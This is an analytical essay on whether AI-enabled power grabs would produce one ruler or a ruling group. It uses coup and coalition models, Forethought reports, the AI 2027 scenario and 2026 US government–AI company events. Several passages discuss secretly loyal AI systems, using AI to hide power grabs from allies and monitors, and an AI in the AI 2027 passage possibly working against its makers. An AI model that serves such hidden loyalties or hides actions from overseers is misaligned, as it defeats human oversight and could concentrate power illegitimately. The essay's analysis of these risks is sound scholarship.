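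The leader would have no more hours in the day than his allies to choose which people to replace, confirm that the new systems worked and deal with whatever went wrong. He could hand much of this to AI, but so could his allies if they had equally good systems. Speed therefore favours him mainly when he has exclusive access to such systems, and the argument depends on that access more than it first appears to.

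The evidence from 2026 suggests that insiders would have had time to notice a leader's attempt to rule alone. People still directed most of the coding at Google DeepMind, so a leader there could not have automated the company without his engineers' knowledge. That could change quickly if AI began to improve itself with little human help. Huxiu reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a legal cooling-off period after a company trains a breakthrough model. The company could not use that model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. This delay could help a worried ally of the leader who was willing to leak information or refuse to cooperate.

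Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree on safeguards before any of them knows who will be in a position to take over. Conspirators planning a coup together would have the same reason to protect themselves from one another, and might insist from the start that the machines obey all of them.

### One master or several

Forethought's report cites the fact that many powerful offices already have one holder as a reason to expect machines that obey a single person. There is one president and one commander-in-chief, and most companies have one chief executive. Machines that copied the existing chain of command would put that person at the top. But the report usually refers to "one person or a small group", and its three risk factors don't rule out three partners building systems that obey all of them.

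In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) starts from a similar premise but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that owners of wealth and holders of power have always needed other people's skills and labour, and that AI and robots could end that dependence. Even a feudal lord needed a steward to manage his estate, a marshal to keep discipline and a clerk to do the accounts. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. An elite with robot workers and AI surveillance would have less to fear from riots and strikes.

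Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory and sells cars to pay for food, clothes and servants. With advanced AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and do its housework. It would then hardly need a market. At the extreme, a tiny elite lives in "palace households" and everyone else is destitute or dead. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He also mentions a variant in which members of an elite club trade essential resources only with one another.

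Carvalho explains why these rich households might stop needing the poor, but not why one household would obey another. A family with its own food, factories and guards might even be harder to command than a minister who depends on the state for his salary and soldiers. His account therefore supports the premise that AI could replace ordinary people's work, but not the premise that one person would control all the machines.

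Carvalho also describes how one household could dominate the rest. If the best AI stays expensive, he expects a few companies with close ties to the security services to control it, and they could punish opponents by cutting off their access. A family whose robots ran on such a company's models would be at the mercy of whoever controlled the company. If advanced AI became cheap enough for anyone to run, nobody could make that threat. Carvalho thought cheap advanced AI had become much more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, though still far from certain.

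## The view that a small group would hold control together

One reason to expect several rulers instead of one is that different people may hold the assets needed to take control. A company with the world's best AI would still have no army and no legal authority to command one, while a president has both but has to get AI from someone else. If nobody can take control without combining such assets, each holder can refuse to join unless they get a share of power.

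### Who holds what

In the United States the president commands the armed forces, while private companies own the leading AI models. Other firms supply the chips and much of the computing power. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. These companies dominate their markets but are small compared with a large state. 80,000 Hours points out that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP.

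Holding an asset gives someone a strong claim only if the others cannot get it elsewhere. A formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 shows how much this matters. It gives each partner the average amount that his arrival adds when the partners arrive in a random order. Suppose a head of government needs an AI company to take control, and any one of n equally good companies will do. The head of government completes the partnership unless he arrives first, which happens one time in n + 1, so his share is n/(n + 1). The companies split the rest equally.

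| Equally good AI companies | Share of the head of government | Share of each company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 83% | 3% |

If there is only one suitable AI company and one suitable chip maker, each of the three partners gets a third. If several companies bid against one another, each may get even less than the table shows.

A company can receive a share of the gains without sharing control. If the ruler can replace it quickly, it cannot block him, however well he pays it. Under the test of veto and removal, the argument works only for assets that are hard to replace and are held by different people.

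In some cases one organisation already holds most of the assets. Google builds leading models, runs its own data centres and designs its own chips, although it relies on others to manufacture them. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) argues that Beijing has eliminated the tension between public and private power. If Communist Party leaders can order a company to hand over its models, its owners have little to bargain with, and any sharing of power would have to happen inside the Party.

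### An alliance between a head of government and a company

In Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, nonplus estimated the chance of control by fewer than 25 people at about 23 percent and broke that figure down by who takes over. The estimate assumes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and solved alignment. Someone who thought there was a 60 percent chance of both this century would therefore put the chance of both occurring and leading to such a takeover at about 14 percent.

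The numbers are the judgement of one person, nonplus, who made gut estimates of the smaller steps in each route, fed them into a simple model and combined the results with gut estimates of the whole. The ranges are wide, and the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the exact percentages because it depends on reasons that other people can examine.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without one account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company.

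In the autocratic route, the ruler already commands the army and can probably command the companies too. Whether he would rule alone depends largely on whether his allies could still remove him when he gained AI. Svolik calls a dictator established if his allies have lost that power, and contested if they still have it.

The democratic route starts with at least two people, neither of whom could easily succeed alone. The head of government needs the company's AI to get past courts, a legislature and elections, and the company needs someone who can keep the police, regulators and armed forces from stopping it.

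To estimate the chance of one-person rule from the 23 percent figure, we would also need to know how often one partner in each route ends up dominating the others.

### Whether a government can check its companies

nonplus gives company leaders a low chance because their own government could see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note, makes much the same assumption. A state starts with far more armed force than any company, can monitor what the company does, and can seize it or threaten to. Events in the United States in 2026 offer some evidence about this.

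On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order in June had requested only voluntary access to leading models, up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the outcome as de facto licensing.

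The government could keep a leading company's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. But stopping sales would not prevent a company from using unreleased models to seize power.

The government also clashed with Anthropic over how the armed forces could use its Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

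The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

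Anthropic was in effect asking for a veto over two uses of its AI, and the government refused. The government's argument supports part of the case for shared rule, since it rests on the premise that a company has some power over an army that uses its models. The Pentagon could shut the company out, but it would lose capability unless another supplier offered something as good.

There is weaker evidence that a government can see what its companies are doing. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites earlier in the year, and that the company had not noticed the intrusion. If a company can miss what its own agents do to government websites, officials cannot count on detecting a plot that the company's leaders are trying to hide.

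A government may also choose not to use its power. On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, Donald Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The agreement provides for company-led testing and outside reviews instead of new federal requirements. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Görgen objects that the agreement leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

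The president and the companies had strong reasons to cooperate. In *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (2026), Basu describes their fortunes as so closely tied that neither could disown a failure. Trump had staked his legacy on winning the AI race, and the industry had bet billions of dollars on the policies he was creating. According to one analysis Basu cites, the biggest data-centre companies had spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than AI had brought in. In June, Fortunato had already called the relationship between Washington and a few AI firms "mutual capture".

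The signatories made a public agreement about safety, and none of this was a plan to seize power. Because several companies signed, the president did not depend on any one of them. Still, the episode exposes a gap in the argument that governments will restrain companies. The June order suggests that a company would struggle to take over against its government's wishes, but a company allied with the head of government would not have to overcome that opposition. This makes such an alliance more worrying than a company acting alone.

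### A committee of executives and officials

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger group. In one of the scenario's two endings, a committee of ten to twenty people controls the world's most powerful AI.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI does most of its research. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that the newest system may be working against its makers. The White House already fears that the company is becoming too powerful, so it expands its contract with OpenBrain to create a joint Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea when employees protest. The committee then votes 6–4 to slow down.

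OpenBrain's slowdown lets China catch up, so the president looks for more computing power. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and make them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The other companies' leaders support the plan in return for concessions, including places in the combined project. They get a share of control because they have computing power the president wants and could make trouble if he took it without a deal.

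The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI, which prevents any member from secretly using superintelligent advice to plot against the others.

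Some members fantasise about taking over the world. Several people in a position to try have moral objections, while others fear betrayal by the AI or by allies who lose their nerve. The safety team has also switched to a system whose reasoning people can read, which makes a secret loyalty easier to detect.

This comes close to shared rule, but the scenario leaves some powers unclear. If approval by the full committee means that everyone must agree, each member can veto new instructions for the AI. The earlier 6–4 vote suggests that a majority decides other matters, in which case no single member can veto them. The president also makes at least one major decision himself. After consulting his advisers and the committee, he chooses to try to defeat China instead of seeking a compromise.

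The open records matter most during the 2028 election. Committee members support different candidates, and none can get campaign advice from the AI without the others finding out. They agree to give both major parties the same access, partly out of principle and partly because a disgruntled member could go to the press or Congress.

*AI 2027* predicts that this arrangement "can't last indefinitely". Voters would eventually understand how much power the committee had and demand it back. The members would then have to surrender control or use the AI to subvert democracy, perhaps after purging some of their colleagues. A divided committee might bring in Congress, because the AI systems would not all be working for one side. But ambitious members could outvote the objectors, purge them or placate them with concessions. Some might refuse to give up power because they feared that a more open government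 would use AI to uncover their past crimes.

The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This makes it a well-considered example of how a group could come to share control, although one story is not enough to show how likely that is. The real agreement of September 2026 was much weaker than the fictional one.

### An international project that becomes a government

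Governments could share control too. Forethought's note on world government considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI gained a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. The project would have to decide whose instructions the AGI should follow, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries before anyone could stop it. The board would then be the world government in practice, unless it chose to give power back.

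This outcome would require AI progress to be very fast, continue for long enough and happen mostly inside one project. Nobody yet knows whether these conditions will be met. According to the note, other outcomes are also possible, including bottlenecks that let competitors catch up and a takeover by misaligned AI.

If AGI gives one project this much power, the project's ownership would matter a great deal. A private company's AGI would probably obey the chief executive or follow the company's governance rules. Even under those rules, the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once he had AGI. A national project would answer to a government, but foreign countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts unless the project shared its models. A consortium of countries would be harder to threaten because it would have more armed force, fewer opponents and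 perhaps the whole chip supply chain.

The note therefore favours a multilateral project limited to democracies, whose other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. Giving every country a say would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and pushing for this might lead it to build AGI alone. A wider electorate might also choose authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries that the note cites, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. The note adds that replacing a single ruler with a coalition of democracies would bring most of the gain in moral diversity, and that then including everyone else would add much less.

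Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. If every person had one vote, the fastest-growing country could take control. Giving every country one vote would prevent this, but around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed shares that favour larger countries avoid both problems and might persuade the United States to join, but they could become very unfair if populations later changed.

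Whether such a coalition really shared rule would depend on how many votes a decision required. Suppose the leading country has 52 of 100 votes and its four partners have 20, 12, 8 and 8. If a simple majority is enough, the leading country decides everything. If decisions require 67 votes, it needs the support of at least one partner. The partner with 20 votes could then block a decision with any two of the others, but no partner could block one alone.

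Finally, the note recommends a temporary arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Designing a world government is very hard, and people might do it much better later with AI's help. The model is Intelsat, an international satellite communications organisation that began under interim agreements in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973. The United States initially had about 61 percent of the votes on Intelsat's governing committee, but important decisions also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 percent of the votes.

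Intelsat's members could renegotiate without worrying that the committee would use its satellites to conquer them. A board with superintelligence, or its strongest member, could refuse to leave when the board's term ended. The note does not explain how the other members would enforce the deadline, though it describes itself as unfinished and its recommendations as weakly held.

### What the partners would need afterwards

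The main objection to all these forms of shared rule is that a leader may need allies to gain control but not to keep it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise this objection about a coup leader's closest allies, and the summary of AI 2027 makes the same point about the committee in its scenario.

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes two ways AI could make a ruler less dependent on others. It could watch his subordinates more closely, for example by noticing a change in an official's spending or meetings without the help of informants. It could also replace them. Dictators have often chosen loyal but incompetent subordinates because capable ones are more dangerous, and AI might give them both loyalty and competence. Gunitsky doubts it will be that easy. He recalls a Stanisław Lem story in which a robot king kills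 his ministers and family and merges with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams then conspire against him.

How soon a partner becomes dispensable depends on what he contributed.

| Contribution | Why the partners need it at first | Whether they need its holder later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Soldiers and officials obey lawful orders | Hardly, if AI systems obey regardless of the law |
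| Human troops | They can seize buildings and stop opponents | No, once robots can defeat them |
| Trained AI models | They do the work of many people | Hardly, once another partner has a copy and can improve it |
| Supplies of new chips | They allow the AI to expand | Yes, until another partner can make enough of them |

An alliance between a president and an AI company could end with either of them in charge. Before the armed forces adopt the company's AI, the president can send troops to seize its models. After they adopt it, the company's chief executive could turn secretly loyal systems against the president, as Reeves does in Forethought's story.

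Chip makers could keep their bargaining power longer than a president or an AI company could, because chips wear out and new factories take years to build. But an alliance between a president and an AI company excludes them, and the committee in *AI 2027* draws its executives from companies that build AI models. An international project that included the countries in the chip supply chain would give chip makers a place in the group. The project's strongest member would still need those countries after the project had won control, at least until it could make advanced chips itself.

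## Whether allies can stop one member from taking everything

A partner whom the leader no longer needs may still keep his place if the other partners would defend him. The leader might be able to remove any one of them but not all of them at once, and each has reason to fear being next. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this bargaining among captains, generals and party bosses. In these models, nobody outside the group can make its members keep their promises.

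### Why a leader might want allies who can depose him

A leader recruits supporters by promising them a share of power, but once he has won, he would gain by breaking the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that it hurts the leader too, because people who expect him to cheat them won't fight for him. He does better if he lets his supporters meet and share information, so that they can depose him if he cheats them.

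In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects a steady income and has to fight off challengers who arrive at random times. Captains help him win these battles, at some cost to themselves. Between battles he can rule without them, so he is tempted to withhold their pay. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so a captain he cheats will desert him but the others won't find out. If he has what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains talk to one another, and when he cheats one, none of them fights for him the next time a challenger appears. A strong court can also bring on a challenge immediately.

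Myerson gives an example in which the ruler's income is 90 and both he and his challengers have 30 captains. A captain needs 2.5 to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. Allowing for the risk of defeat, this position is worth 100 to him over time. If he stopped paying, he would keep the whole 90 until the next challenger arrived, which is worth 360. A weak court therefore cannot hold him to his promise to pay, but a strong court can, because he would lose everything as soon as he broke it. The captains can foresee this before the first battle, so only a leader with a strong court gets an army.

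That leader gives five-sixths of his income to people who could remove him, so he shares rule under the test of veto and removal. He is still better off than an absolute leader, who could not recruit any captains against rivals this strong.

Myerson acknowledges that some rulers, such as Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, abused their own courtiers. He thinks their early supporters must have misjudged them, much like a general who overestimates his chance of being kept on. Once in power, a tyrant can make his courtiers so suspicious of one another that they never coordinate against him.

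The court's captains also need a say in whom the leader recruits, because he would have no reason to pay a captain he could replace at no cost. They need somewhere to meet, too. Myerson suggests that a secret organisation such as al-Qaeda may depend on a safe base for this reason. People plotting an AI-enabled coup would also find it hard to build trust without a safe place to meet.

### Small grabs and empty threats

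Myerson's captains find out when the leader cheats one of them, but the allies in Svolik's model see only unclear signs of what the dictator is doing. He might put a loyal officer in charge of the capital's garrison or take over a ministry's budget. The allies can stop him only with a coup, which may fail and get them killed, so they tolerate steps that are small or ambiguous. Each step also makes a later coup less likely to succeed. After enough steps, the allies can no longer credibly threaten one, and the contested dictatorship has become an established one.

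A simple example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the allies value a successful coup at 100, a failed one at −50 and doing nothing at 20. If a coup has a chance q of success, it is worth

100q − 50(1 − q),

which is more than 20 only if q is above about 47 percent. Say the chance starts at 65 percent and each grab takes off five points. After four grabs it is down to 45 percent, and the allies won't act however clearly they see the fifth.

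A purge is hard to hide from the victim's colleagues, so secrecy doesn't explain every case. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, concentrates on timing. Removing a rival is dangerous at first, because the remaining elites may strike before they are purged too, but it makes the ruler safer later. Koga's model predicts that rulers will purge rivals when the elites are temporarily too weak to mount a coup. A leader who has just received a much better AI system, and whose allies will have their own copies in six months, would be in that position.

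Allies may also fail to act because each hopes that somebody else will. In the volunteer's dilemma, any one person can save the whole group by accepting a personal loss. Suppose every ally gains 100 if a power grab is stopped, and whoever speaks out first loses 30. If they all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody speaks is 9 percent with two allies, 22 percent with five and 28 percent with twenty. A larger ruling group has more people who could raise the alarm, but each has less reason to do it.

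A leader can encourage this hesitation. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on LessWrong, argues that senior leaders can seize power mostly without active help, as long as potential opponents stay out of the way. Leaders can keep opponents passive by making each step so ambiguous that doing nothing is the sensible choice. A leader who consolidated power this way would be well placed to take command of AI-enabled forces as they arrived.

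### Councils and parties

Regular meetings might help allies who can't see what the leader is doing. Boix and Svolik (2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2013) use this idea to explain why so many dictators set up bodies that could limit them. Between 1950 and 1990, 80 to 90 percent of dictatorships had a political party, and even those without a party or legislature often had a ruling council or politburo. An ally who receives less than he expected may not know whether the government had a bad year or the leader cheated him. If he sits on a council that discusses the budget, he has a better chance of finding out. The leader also benefits, because his allies are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding.

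This works only while the allies can punish the leader for what they discover. If power shifts far enough towards him, he can abandon the council or ignore it. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and leaves him less discretion over power and resources. A defence minister has that kind of access if officers take orders from him, but a seat in cabinet meetings isn't enough.

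A dictator may create a council to make himself safer. Timoneda (2020) argues in *Institutions as Signals* that weak dictators bring more people into the ruling coalition so that any group of plotters makes up a smaller part of it, and then set up visible institutions to advertise how much support they have. In his model, this makes coups rarer and less likely to succeed. A new council could therefore mean that the allies have gained a check on the leader, or that he has diluted their power.

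The same doubt would apply to a board that oversees a government's AI. Its members have a real check on the leader if they can suspend the systems without his cooperation, but if they only receive briefings, he could stop providing them.

### When expelling one partner endangers the others

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), which became the 2008 article *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, models a group with no leader. Each person has some amount of power, and any people who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest for good. Everyone wants above all to stay in, and after that to have as large a share of the power as possible. Nobody can credibly promise to stop after the first expulsion.

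A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could expel the others and then be self-enforcing itself. Two people with unequal power don't form a self-enforcing coalition, because the stronger has more than half the power and can expel the weaker, and one person alone is self-enforcing by definition.

A group of three people with power 3, 4 and 5 is stable. No one has more than half of the total of 12. Any two together do and could expel the third, but the stronger of the pair would then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so the three stay together without having to trust one another.

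Now a fourth person arrives with power 10. The first three hold 12 of the total of 22. They would be stable without him, so they expel him, even though he is at least twice as strong as any of them. He can't save himself by offering two of them a deal, because he is stronger than any two combined and could expel them afterwards. If he had 13, he would hold more than half of the total of 25 and could rule alone.

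| Members' power | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 9 | 5 rules alone |
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 22 | 3, 4 and 5 expel 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 25 | 13 rules alone |

Growing stronger is dangerous for the fourth member until he is strong enough to win. With a strength of 11 he would still be excluded, but with 13 he would have everything. He therefore has good reason to hide his strength until he can win, or to gain enough to win in one jump.

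When the members have nearly equal power, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A group of four is unstable because three of them can expel the fourth and then stop. Three out of five can do the same, and so can the strongest three out of six, who hold slightly more than half the power. In a group of seven, a majority that expelled the others would have four, five or six members. Those sizes are all unstable, so nobody wants to start an expulsion and risk being expelled next. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, so a group of the previous size is just short of a majority.

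Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. This suggests that an alliance between a head of government and an AI company, which nonplus ranks among the most likely routes to control by a few people, would be unstable. The partners would be safe from each other only if neither had more than half of the power, which requires an exactly equal split. A third partner with independent power, such as an army chief or a chip supplier, would make the alliance more stable, as long as no partner had more power than the other two combined.

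### Soldiers who need no promises

Myerson's leader accepts a court because he can't win without captains. If he had machines with the fighting strength of 30 captains and didn't have to pay them, then in Myerson's example he would keep the whole 90 and still have an even chance against each challenger. His position would be worth 600 instead of 100. Real machines are expensive to build and run, but the leader wouldn't have to convince them that he would keep his word, so he would have no reason to let anyone judge him.

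Human captains would still matter until the machines were ready. By Myerson's reasoning, they should refuse to help a leader who will have such machines later, unless they can control the machines too. Their say over recruitment would have to cover which AI systems the state uses and whose orders those systems follow, because a leader who could put his own systems in charge of the palace guard could replace the captains.

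Safety from outside attack would also weaken some of the allies' threats. If the allies together are too weak to depose the leader, they can hurt him only when a challenger arrives. If no challenger ever comes, he can cheat them and lose nothing. Only allies strong enough to depose him without outside help can still restrain him. AI might make a ruler this safe from challengers, especially if his regime covered the whole world.

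A group of equals would also have reason to shrink. Myerson considers an oligarchy whose members divide everything equally, so each newcomer takes a full share from the others. In his example, where a challenger arrives every five years on average, competition between such groups leads to 18 members on each side, compared with 30 captains when each side has a single leader. With a challenger every ten years, the oligarchies would be slightly larger, at 20 members, but they shrink quickly once challenges become much rarer. If challengers come less than once every 20 years, each group would always prefer to be smaller than its rivals, and the equilibrium size falls to zero. In practice some minimum number of people would have to remain, but secure oligarchs would have little reason to add members and some reason to drop them.

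### Speed, secrecy and the cost of removal

AI could help or hurt the allies in Svolik's model, depending on who has it and what it does. In the earlier example, the leader needed four grabs to make the allies' threat empty. If they have a 30 percent chance of noticing each grab, and noticing any one forces him to give up, his chance of completing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

| Change | Grabs needed | Chance that each goes unnoticed | Chance that he succeeds |
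|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 70% | 24% |
| All members share monitoring tools | 4 | 40% | 3% |
| The leader uses AI to hide his actions | 4 | 90% | 66% |
| One large jump replaces four small steps | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| A failed removal costs the allies nothing | 9 | 70% | 4% |

AI could let a leader gain a large advantage over his allies without their noticing, even though large gains are normally easier to notice than small ones. He might do it by training a better system in a data centre that they never visit. A head of government who wanted to add 10,000 soldiers to his personal guard would have to recruit, house and feed them, and his generals would hear about it. If he ran 10,000 more copies of an AI system instead, the only visible sign might be a larger bill for computing power.

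The same monitoring software could strengthen the allies or isolate them. If every member can read the instructions that the others give the AI, as the committee members can in *AI 2027*, an attempt to seize power is hard to hide. If only the leader can read them, he learns which allies are talking to one another and what they plan. He could then separate them before they agreed on anything, which would turn a strong court into the absolutism of Myerson's model, where each captain deals with the leader separately.

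Rulers who keep other people uninformed have usually ended up less informed themselves. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of recent research, discusses why dictators restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. A newspaper that exposes an incompetent governor is useful to the dictator, but it can also warn the dictator's rivals about what he is doing. AI that monitored the governor and reported only to the dictator would give him the same information without alerting his rivals.

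How much the allies lose if a coup fails matters as much as their chance of noticing a grab. If AI surveillance let the ruler track down every plotter and punish their families, the allies might lose 200 instead of 50. They would then need a 73 percent chance of success, and since they start with 65 percent, they would never act. A group could instead let its members cut off the leader's access to the AI by a simple vote. If supporters of a failed vote lost nothing, they would act on any chance of success above 20 percent, and the leader would need nine grabs to be safe.

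Making removal harder for everyone doesn't necessarily protect the weaker members, though. In the stable group with power 3, 4 and 5, raising the share needed to expel someone from more than half to more than two-thirds would make the members with 4 and 5 stable as a pair, because the stronger has only 56 percent of their combined power. Together they hold 9 of the group's 12 units of power, which is enough to expel the third. Under the lower threshold, they held back for fear of turning on each other afterwards, but the higher threshold removes that fear. If expulsion took more than four-fifths, no two members could expel the third and all three would stay.

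| Share of power needed to expel someone | What happens to 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| More than half | All three stay |
| More than two-thirds | 4 and 5 expel 3 |
| More than four-fifths | All three stay |

In this group, the weakest member would lose his place under a two-thirds rule. People designing joint controls over an AI system might choose such a rule because it sounds safer than a simple majority.

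### When power shifts or nobody can measure it

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each person's power is fixed and that everyone knows how much the others have. AI could undermine both assumptions. If the power of the strongest of the three members, who started with 5, doubled every six months while the others' doubled every year, that member would outweigh the other two combined in just under six months.

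The other two might see this coming and still not stop him. At the start they have 7 of the 12 units between them, so they could expel him. But the member with 4 would then expel the member with 3. The member with 3 loses his place whether he acts or waits, so he gains nothing by helping unless his partner can make an unbreakable promise to keep him. The fear of being expelled next held the group together when power was fixed, but now it prevents the group from dealing with a member who is pulling ahead.

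Allies can count a rival's tanks, and perhaps his chips and robots, but it is much harder to judge an AI system he has never shown them or to know whom it secretly obeys. In the four-member example, three partners can safely expel a fourth who has 10, but they lose if he has 13. If they can't tell which he has, they may leave him alone, and the group survives longer than the model predicts. They may also attack early for fear that he will soon be too strong. Testing every member's AI systems and sharing the results with all members would reduce the danger of a surprise. It would also let any three partners know exactly when they could safely expel the fourth.

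In the model, members can expel a partner without fighting or other losses. But Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite a finding that about one-third of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved overt violence. If members expect heavy losses, they may tolerate a partner whom they would expel in the model. Actual ruling groups therefore need not have 3, 7 or 15 members, and those exact numbers are the least reliable part of the theory. Regardless of those numbers, the weaker partner in a pair is in danger whenever the stronger one can remove him with little loss.

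AI could make real expulsions more like those in the model. If a ruling group ran the army, the treasury and the police through a single AI system, its members might be able to expel someone by cancelling his access, without using force. That would make a majority more dangerous to the members outside it. A member with robots that obeyed only him could still fight back, so separate forces would give members some protection that a shared system would not.

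All these models also include only human members. An AI system that obeys one member adds to his power, but one that refuses some orders is more like an extra member whom nobody can bribe. If such a system had power 10 alongside the members with 3, 4 and 5, and refused to help expel anyone, no two human members could reach a majority of the 22 units without it. All three could shut it down, since they have 12, but any one of them could prevent that by refusing to join.

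## How often shared rule has become one-person rule

Formal models can explain how a leader escapes his allies' control, but they do not measure how often this happens. Nobody has a direct count of ruling groups that ended up under one person, partly because outsiders rarely learn when the last ally lost the power to block the leader's decisions. Political scientists have instead counted the dictators whom insiders removed and scored how much personal control dictators had over their armies and parties.

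### Leaders removed by insiders

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 who neither died naturally nor left through a regular procedure, such as an election or a vote by a ruling body.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
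| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Roughly a third of all dictators in the period left in ways that Svolik set aside, so insiders forced out about 45 percent of the total. The real figure is probably higher, because this one excludes leaders voted out by a politburo, who were also removed by insiders.

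Each of the 205 had allies who could depose him, so he shared rule under the test of veto and removal, even if he had seemed all-powerful. But the count doesn't cover what happened after these rulers were deposed. Army officers overthrew Libya's King Idris in 1969, for example, and their leader, Muammar Gaddafi, eventually gained far more personal power than the king had had. The count also leaves out some of the dictators who matter most here, such as Stalin and Mao, who died in office after years in which no colleague had managed to remove them.

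### Scoring a dictator's personal power

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz start with what they call the seizure group, which consists of the people who oust a government and those people's organised supporters. Their database covers 280 authoritarian regimes in existence between 1946 and 2010. According to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of the book, 45 percent of these regimes began with a coup.

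For each dictator and year, the researchers answered eight questions about his control of the armed forces and the ruling party.

| Security forces | Party and government |
|---|---|
| Does he personally control the security services? | Does he give high office to people loyal to him? |
| Does he promote loyal officers or push out others? | Did he create a new party after taking power? |
| Has he set up a guard or paramilitary force of his own? | Does he choose the party's executive committee? |
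| Does he jail or kill officers without a fair trial? | Is that committee missing, or does it approve whatever he decides? |

A statistical model uses the answers to estimate a personalism score from 0 to 1.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the same data in *Personalism in Dictatorships* to trace which of these steps 466 dictators took and in what order. Only 93, or one in five, never took any. The most common first step towards controlling the armed forces was to promote loyal officers, and most dictators who started this way did so in their first year.

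Of 287 dictators who began with one of the six most common moves or pairs of moves against the armed forces, 196 never made another. Promoting a few friends doesn't make someone a sole ruler, so most dictators seem to try to gain personal power, but many don't get very far. The average score for personal power rises quickly in a leader's early years and more slowly after about 20 years, but half of all leaders are out of power within five.

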